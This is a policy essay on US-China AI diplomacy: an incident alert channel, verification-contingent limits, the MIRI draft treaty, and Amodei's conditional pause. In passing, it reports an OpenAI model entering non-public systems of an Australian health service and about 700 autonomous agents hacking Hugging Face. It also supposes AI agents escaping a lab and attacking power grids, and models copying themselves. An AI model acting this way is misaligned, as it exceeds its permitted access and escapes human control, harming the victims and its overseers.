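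The leaders may also have agreed on something broader. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief account on a financial news site, reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase may be another name for the "joint guardrails" that Trump mentioned, and it is just as vague. Trump said he and Xi discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into what the word meant, a serious omission given how loosely his administration uses it. EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also used the summit to oppose global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

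It is unclear whether the planned November session of the dialogue took place. In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the channel, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Two days before the leaders met, the governments still had not announced a separate date for the session. Bessent's account of the trip, as AsiaOne reported it, included the military understanding but no exchange of testing practices. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin published an article by Gilad Abiri about what the dialogue should discuss next, and a caption beside it still described the next session as due that month. Officials may have held the session quietly, counted their Shenzhen conversations as the session, or missed the deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

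The summit provided some evidence on whether talks delay export controls, as hawks fear. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, extending them to foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. This was what McGuire recommends, and Xi still held a friendly meeting with Trump. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who thought the new restrictions would test the relationship, so China may yet respond. It may also have offered less in Shenzhen because of them, but outsiders cannot know.

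### An alert channel without a threshold

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on, but EconoTimes pointed out that they have not said publicly who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

In September Bessent proposed alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but in November he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. Two events from 2026 show why the difference between these thresholds matters. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. In July about 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

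American officials could argue that neither event threatened national security and say nothing to Beijing. They would find it harder to deny that the Hugging Face attack was a serious incident involving an American model. Beijing would presumably want to know about any large group of AI agents that had started attacking outside computers, even if none of the victims were Chinese.

An AI company will usually learn of an accident before its government does. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacked any role for private companies. For the channel to work quickly, each country would need rules requiring companies to report accidents to the officials who run it.

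A communication channel also works only if someone answers. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments said in September that they would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but that arrangement is separate from the AI safety channel.

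The greatest danger is that one government mistakes an accident for an attack. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued that the United States and China lack both shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Suppose AI agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into American power companies. A quick message from Beijing might prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered such an attack could send the same message as an excuse. The message would be more believable if Beijing also said which computers the agents were using and how to shut them out. The Americans could then check part of the story and stop the damage without trusting Beijing.

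Analysts disagree about how much trust must come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after the two sides built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the channel didn't require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries were vulnerable. He wanted named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. Sun is more convincing about the channel, because a country can act on a useful warning from a government it distrusts. Chen's point applies better to subjects such as distillation, where each side thinks the other is acting in bad faith.

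### How the four objections apply

The race camp's four arguments against limits on AI development apply much less to these measures. The table covers cheating, verification and the risk of helping China catch up.

| Measure | Would China gain by cheating? | Could the United States tell? | Could it help China catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in parallel | There is no promise to break | Partly, from China's rules and from testing its public models | Only if officials share detailed methods |
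| Incident channel | Perhaps, by hiding an embarrassing accident | Only if it learned of the accident some other way | Hardly at all |
| Exchange of testing practices | A little, by taking more than it gives | Yes, because engineers can try the methods | Yes, if the tests are detailed enough to train on |
| Joint verification research | Yes, if it could hide a backdoor | Probably, if outsiders can examine the design | Slightly, if engineers reveal how their chips work |
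| Human control of military decisions | Perhaps, if machines react faster | No | No |

Aschenbrenner's argument about a breakout barely applies to these measures, because none of them requires the United States to pause while China might continue in secret. The backdoor is an exception, because it would do no harm during the research but could be disastrous if the two countries later relied on the tool to enforce a cap.

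China's record on earlier agreements matters most for the military understanding, which nobody can check. An American general would be foolish to plan as if Chinese weapons will always require a human decision. The record also matters somewhat for the incident channel, since a government that has concealed a weapons programme might also conceal an AI accident.

The objection about technology transfer remains the strongest, and it applies mainly to detailed tests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cited, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he thought distrust could hinder even those.

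### Whether modest steps slow the race

A hawk can accept all of this and still think the measures don't address the main problem. They are safe largely because they leave both countries free to build whatever they like. Washington might learn through a hotline that a Chinese AI has escaped, but the hotline would not stop a company in either country from building an AI that nobody could control. Harjani, who is not a hawk, also expects the channel to do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage.

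Modest steps could make things slightly worse if leaders mistook them for a solution, because a president who can announce "guardrails" after a friendly summit is under less pressure to negotiate real ones.

Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. He replies that the countries have to start somewhere, and that modest contact could provide "a more solid foundation" than an ambitious treaty that fails. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear tests. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. A treaty the two governments had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests came into force in 1990.

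The precedent only partly supports the advocates. The scientists helped remove a technical obstacle, but both governments had already agreed on the limit, and by 1988 their leaders wanted to reduce tensions. Chinese and American officials have not agreed on any limit on AI development, and Trump has said he is wary of new guardrails. More meetings may help officials get to know one another without making either government want a limit.

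The reply is stronger for research on inspection methods than for contacts between the two countries. Most of the tools that inspectors would need for a serious AI agreement are still years away, and engineers could work on them before politicians agree on what to limit. The two governments would waste a little money if they paid for that research now and never signed anything. But if they waited until a frightening accident made both of them want a limit, they would have to either sign one they could barely check or spend years on the research while development continued.

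## Limits that take effect only with verification

Research on inspection methods is useful only if governments eventually agree on something to inspect. Some cooperation advocates have therefore designed limits that account for the possibility that China might cheat. Under these verification-contingent proposals, a limit takes effect, or stays in force, only if each country can check that the other is complying. Unlike Sheehan, who avoids the problem of broken promises by asking for none, these proposals ask both governments for a very large promise, but they release each government from it if the checks fail.

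How well this protects the United States depends on how often inspectors look and how good they are. Suppose they check for hidden work every m months, and each check has a chance p of exposing it. On average, a cheating country then faces 1/p checks up to and including the one that catches it. If it works in secret at a fraction f of its normal speed,

average progress before discovery = f × m ÷ p

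If China ran a secret programme at half speed, and inspectors checked every three months with a 40 percent chance of detecting it each time, China would gain 3.75 months on average before being caught. That would erase an American lead of three months, but not one of eight. Monthly checks with the same chance of detection would cut the gain to 1.25 months. However, the formula overstates the inspectors' chances, because a site that fools them once will probably fool them again.

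### The draft superintelligence treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed design, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It includes a treaty text with numbered articles. They don't expect governments to sign it soon, but they want a text ready in case leaders become frightened enough to ask for one.

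In Article I, each country promises not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from building it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector who found a forbidden training run would not have to prove what it was for.

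Article III would put a council in charge, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body running the system day to day. The head of that body could change a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Article IV sets the limits on training:

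| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it first |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that already exists | Banned, with the same exceptions |

Companies passed the upper limit some time ago. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what size of training run is dangerous and because better algorithms each year produce more capable models from the same amount of compute. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. Aschenbrenner cites the naval limits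 of the same period as a warning. Scher and colleagues claim only that precedents show such limits are possible, not that they work.

Before a training run in the middle range, the company would hand over its training code and data for review. Inspectors from both countries would be present in the data centre, and either side could refuse permission. The inspectors could not take any data away. The run could use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body could pause it if the model began to show worrying abilities.

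Hawks will not like Chinese officials reading American training code. The largest training run the officials could review would be about a quarter the size of R1's, so the resulting model would be of little use to them, but the code might still reveal methods that work at any size.

The articles on chips are meant to stop anyone from training a large model in secret. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach the amount of training that is banned. Scher and colleagues would not rely on owners to register their chips, because each government will assume that the other is hiding some. They want police and intelligence agencies to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Enough unmonitored chips would be dangerous even if they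 became a small share of the world's total.

Article VIII restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. If such research continued, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to cover. Inspectors could also compare training runs with the list of approved techniques, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

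### Spying, inspections and leaving

The United States and China would each run their own verification, so neither would have to trust an international agency. The technical body would give them information about declared training runs. The draft also protects what arms control treaties call national technical means, which are the satellites, aircraft and signals interception that one country uses to monitor another without its help. In several Cold War treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

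The definition in Scher and colleagues' draft also includes cyber methods. This is awkward because a company that finds an intruder on its network can't tell whether he came to check for forbidden training or to copy the model, and the US government already accuses Chinese hackers of stealing technology.

Inspections of suspicious sites have a more serious weakness. Article III requires both members of the council to approve these "challenge inspections". Read literally, this would let China veto an inspection of a Chinese site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. Washington would still learn something from a Chinese veto, and an American president could treat it as a failed check, but the treaty would work better if it stated that a veto counts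 as one.

If one country accuses another of cheating, Article XI sets out how to settle the dispute, so that countries don't resort too quickly to the "protective actions" in Article XII. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. In a serious case, countries could then disrupt the forbidden project by other means, which comes close to the sabotage that Delaney analysed and carries the same danger of war.

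Under Article I, only members may own or operate the chips that could lead to superintelligence, and everyone else is to be denied them, so a country could not escape the treaty's limits by leaving. This would strongly deter most countries from leaving, but it would be a much weaker deterrent for America and China, the two countries that are supposed to enforce the rule. America could leave with more chips than any other country, and China would have to decide whether to risk a war over it.

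Scher and colleagues considered a version of the agreement in which governments would dismantle the existing chips and the factories that make them. Leaving would then be much less attractive, because a country that quit might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this version because people would lose the AI they already use. Keeping the chips and factories means less warning time if a country quits, which matters as much to Beijing as to Washington.

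The articles answer the race camp's objections unevenly:

| Objection | Main articles that answer it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A breakout is too tempting | IV and V keep secret runs small and slow, and XII threatens penalties | A country with a powerful model already needs far less computing power to improve it |
| Nobody could check | IV puts inspectors in data centres; V to VII cover chips, IX research and X suspicious sites | Chips that a government hid before it signed |
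| China breaks its promises | I, XI and XII attach a cost to breaking this one | Few countries besides the United States could make China pay it |
| China would use the time to catch up | IV and VIII stop training and research in both countries | The United States would still give up its lead |

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead. They accept that loss because they expect superintelligence built with present methods to escape control, whoever builds it. Someone who thinks that risk is much lower, as Amodei does, could accept every article on verification and still reject the agreement.

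### Less detailed designs

PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to make them safe. It wants China to sign as well, so Amodei's January objection to democracies stopping alone doesn't apply to this proposal. But China's signature alone would be a weak guarantee of compliance, as it was when China signed the ban on biological weapons.

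The Contain and Verify proposal starts from the hawks' goal of building very powerful AI before China does. China could still build it later, so winning the race would not end the danger unless America somehow prevented that. Whatever allowed America to monitor and restrain Chinese development after winning would also help the two countries restrain each other beforehand. The proposal therefore calls for both to accept verifiable limits on their AI while spreading defences against misuse, which would reduce the damage if verification failed. These defences might work against AI-assisted hackers, but few people who fear superintelligence think defences would stop it.

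In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes capping something much easier to see, the gigawatts of new data centre capacity that the United States and China may each build. He expects the next stage of the race, in which AI improves itself, to need enormous amounts of new capacity, so he thinks even a crude cap would cause a significant delay. He would verify the cap with methods borrowed from nuclear inspectors. Governments would declare their large data centres, an agency would keep accounts of chips and memory, and inspectors could visit at short notice.

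Wenger also argues that the companies would benefit. None can slow down alone without falling behind, but together they could save a great deal of money while customers learned to use existing models. He accepts that the stock market would probably fall.

Wenger's cap would be fairly easy to check, but it would leave a lot of computing power unrestricted. If 10,000 H100s need 10 megawatts, a one-gigawatt site holds about a million of them. Those could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft, in about a month. Because the cap covers only new buildings, it would not affect a site that was already running. Companies could also replace old chips with ones that do more work for the same electricity. Wenger doesn't explain what should happen if inspectors find an undeclared site.

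Goldstein and Salib (2025) reject limits altogether in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They argue that AI disarmament is much harder than nuclear disarmament, because a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, but one that gives up advanced AI also loses medicines and economic growth. Copying a model costs almost nothing. If the leader always gave its best model to its rival, neither could dominate the other. But either government might secretly keep a better model than the one it shared.

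The proposed solution is for the two governments to merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, perhaps OpenAI with DeepSeek, and make the result the best AI laboratory in the world, with the highest salaries and the most computing power. Each country would get its own version of every model, and the two would split the computing power for running them roughly equally. As long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead, neither government would need to fear the other's private projects. Leaks between the two countries' researchers, which companies normally try to prevent, would help the joint laboratory.

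This is an ingenious way to deal with cheating, since a country that was cheated would still own the joint laboratory's latest model and would start close behind the cheater. But shared ownership doesn't remove the need for inspections. To know that the joint laboratory was the best, each government would have to know that the other wasn't hiding a better one. Researchers from either country could also take the laboratory's ideas to a secret project at home.

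The equal split would be even harder for hawks to accept. If America has seven times as much usable computing power as China, an equal split of the total would require America to give up about 43 percent of its own. Even if the split covered only the computing power for running models, it would give China what export controls are meant to withhold.

A year and a half later, Goldstein and Salib (2026) took a harder line in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They now want the United States to threaten "throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. McGuire would also pressure China to negotiate, but he wants America to be further ahead when it signs. Goldstein and Salib still think China will reject a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

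| Proposal | What starts it | What happens if a check fails |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Governments sign, then tighten the limits in stages | Talks, sanctions, and possibly disruption of the project |
| PauseAI | A treaty that China also signs | The treaty's negotiators would have to decide |
| Contain and Verify | Both countries accept bounds and checks | Defences limit some of the damage |
| Wenger's power cap | A US–China deal on new data centres | Not specified |
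| Joint laboratory | The two governments merge their best companies | The cheated country keeps the latest shared model |

A limit could also take effect when a specified danger appears, rather than on a set date. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) recommends a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. For example, both countries might agree to stop training any model that could copy itself to outside computers. Companies could carry on as usual until such a model appeared, which should make the pact easier to sign. However, each government would have to find out what the other's unreleased models could do, which is more intrusive than counting chips. A government that saw a warning sign in its own laboratory would also have a reason not to report it.

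### Amodei's conditional pause

In January 2026, Amodei saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, but by September he wanted everyone to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, when it was helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

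He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they could confirm it was keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advanced without checks. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

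The evaluators are meant to make the rest verifiable. They could tell the American government, and perhaps the public, whether a company was really slowing down. The Chinese government would be harder to persuade, since it has no particular reason to believe an American nonprofit about an American company. The evaluators would also reveal nothing about Chinese companies.

For now, Amodei would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026) reports that he also wanted tighter controls on chips, distillation and the theft of models to stop China from narrowing the gap. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed that the industry should slow down. Others were suspicious. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought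 the plan would concentrate power at Anthropic. Trump rejected the idea.

On 6 December 2026, Amodei opposed a pause by American companies alone, but wrote that if there were a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, "then yes, we should do it". In September he had made clear that he was not calling for a halt to training. He now accepts one in principle, on much the same condition as PauseAI, though he is far less hopeful about meeting it. According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), he thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", and the chances of sustaining it for long even lower, but added that "we should try".

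Amodei thinks a looser arrangement is more realistic. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) describes a global slowdown in which democracies regulate themselves and use security and export controls to hold China back, while China restrains its own companies because AI threatens the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds limits on distillation and faster adoption of safeguards by AI companies. EconoTimes reports that these looser measures might give safety researchers one or two more years if all went well, whereas The Express Tribune reports that a global pause would give them at least that long.

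Most of what Amodei prefers requires nothing from Beijing. The exception is his hope that China will slow down by itself, though nobody would verify that it had. This is less inconsistent than it looks, since a government doesn't need inspectors to do what it already wants to do. But there is little sign so far that China wants to slow down. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, thinks AI threatens the Party, but his response is to treat AI as a strategic industry.

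Amodei's doubt about how long a pause would last is easier to defend. Hidden sites get smaller as algorithms improve, governments change, and each year without a disaster makes the pause harder to justify.

China's foreign ministry neither accepted nor rejected the idea. Asked about Amodei's comments two days later, spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on broad consensus, and said measures to stop AI from getting out of control should improve promptly. Reaching that consensus would take much longer than agreeing a deal between two governments. Still, her answer was milder than the ministry's September complaint about fearmongering.

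### When the cheat is not the government

Most of these designs treat China as a single actor that either complies or cheats. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan by the campaign group ControlAI, shows the trouble with this. It proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI, which national regulators would enforce. The regulators would be independent of politicians and could stop training runs, withdraw licences and even dissolve companies. In a red-team exercise, a critic tested the plan against Chinese politics and found several ways it could fail.

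China doesn't really have independent regulators. Its agencies answer to the Party and come under pressure from ministries, local officials and favoured companies. A regulator that overlooks a small breach might later protect a large one. China's civilian nuclear industry suggests a better model. Its regulators are not independent either, but they are competent and work alongside international inspectors.

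Local governments are another weak point. Between 2013 and 2017, during Beijing's campaign to reduce air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitoring equipment to protect local industry. They complied only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Much of the illegal CFC-11 came from the same two provinces. Officials in a poor province might similarly protect an AI company or data centre that brings jobs and prestige. A treaty could offer local officials equipment and training, which would give foreign experts an inoffensive reason to be there.

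Companies have their own reasons to cheat, because China's technology market is fiercely competitive. A company might train several models just under the legal limit and then combine them into a stronger one. The MIRI draft makes this harder, because inspectors read the code of any run above 10²² FLOP. A company avoiding them would need a hundred smaller runs to match the computing power of one run at the upper limit. Chinese companies could also train a model less and run it longer on each answer, which a limit on training does not cover.

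If a single failed check were enough to end the treaty, a company in Anhui could end it by breaking the rules for profit, against Beijing's wishes, and a hawk in either capital who wanted out would only have to wait for a violation. It would be more sensible to give the government a short time to act, which would have to be weeks rather than years, and judge it by its response. Article IV of the MIRI draft leaves room for this by requiring a government that discovers a forbidden training run on its own territory to report and stop it. Beijing could therefore expose a Chinese company without admitting to any cheating of its own.

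Beijing might also keep the treaty for some years and then decide to break it. China has something to lose by cheating while it still needs foreign chips, but that restraint would disappear once it could make enough good chips at home. A long treaty would therefore need to offer other rewards, such as a share of the profits from safe AI or access to the best approved models. The United States, which already has less to lose by cheating, would need such rewards too.

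Some of the remedies would create new dangers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that international restraint can do more harm than good if it concentrates power or unwisely gives ground to authoritarian governments. Giving the Party more direct control over AI companies might improve local officials' compliance but also strengthen the dictatorship that Aschenbrenner and Amodei fear. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring in their plan, but think an unregulated race would put even more power in a few people's hands.

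### Building the checks first

A limit that takes effect only with verification may never take effect, even if the condition is well designed. To verify China's compliance, Americans need access to its data centres, and probably equipment that both sides have helped to design. China will not grant that access without an agreement, and the hawks will not support an agreement until compliance can be checked.

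A partial solution is to start with verification methods that need no other country's permission, such as the spies and satellites already in use. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government's AI testing body lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy verification tools. American companies could test the tools on one another long before any Chinese company saw them. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) also distinguishes methods that one country can use alone from those that require two countries to cooperate.

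The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, would begin with limits on American companies. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it recommends making these limits international if feasible, "the earlier the better". Starting in the US would show whether the rules work and give China something to inspect. A hawk will object that it also slows America first. How much that matters depends on the size of America's lead, and a few weeks of careful testing would use up far less of it than a halt.

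The two governments could then tighten their commitments gradually. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version of their treaty, beginning with openness and confidence-building and ending with the full limits. Each country would take on a little more risk only after seeing the other honour its earlier commitments. If China refused to let inspectors count the chips in a few declared data centres, the United States would learn this before it had given up anything important. Staging takes time, however, so it would not help if superintelligence arrived within a year or two.

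Tools that Americans build alone cannot show that China has declared all its data centres. Beijing would have to let inspectors in, and engineering cannot make it do so. Funding can therefore solve the technical part of this circular problem, but the rest is political.

Some people suspect that a demand for verification is a polite refusal, because a company head who supports a pause only if China joins, and who thinks China almost certainly won't, can go on building as before. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, gives Amodei credit for backing a pause, but Amodei's support requires nothing of Anthropic unless the condition is met. The same suspicion would be just as fair toward a Chinese official who would accept limits once the whole world agreed on them.

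A condition can be hard to meet and still be sincere. During the Cold War, Soviet officials and some Western critics called American demands for intrusive inspections a pretext for blocking agreements, but in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in the treaty on medium-range missiles. Sincerity depends on whether the person who sets the condition helps to meet it. Amodei has done so at home, by opening Anthropic to outside evaluators. Late in November, Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. But Amodei wants to keep China short of chips, and Beijing will probably be slower to open its data centres to a country that withholds them. Hawks reply that Beijing would not open its data centres anyway.

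Washington could test whether Beijing would accept inspections by making a specific offer. It could name the data centres it wanted to visit and the limit it would accept in return, and let Chinese inspectors into American sites on the same terms. American voters might well support this, since 64 percent of American adults in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC thought AI was developing too fast. If Beijing refused, opponents of cooperation would have much better evidence than they have now.
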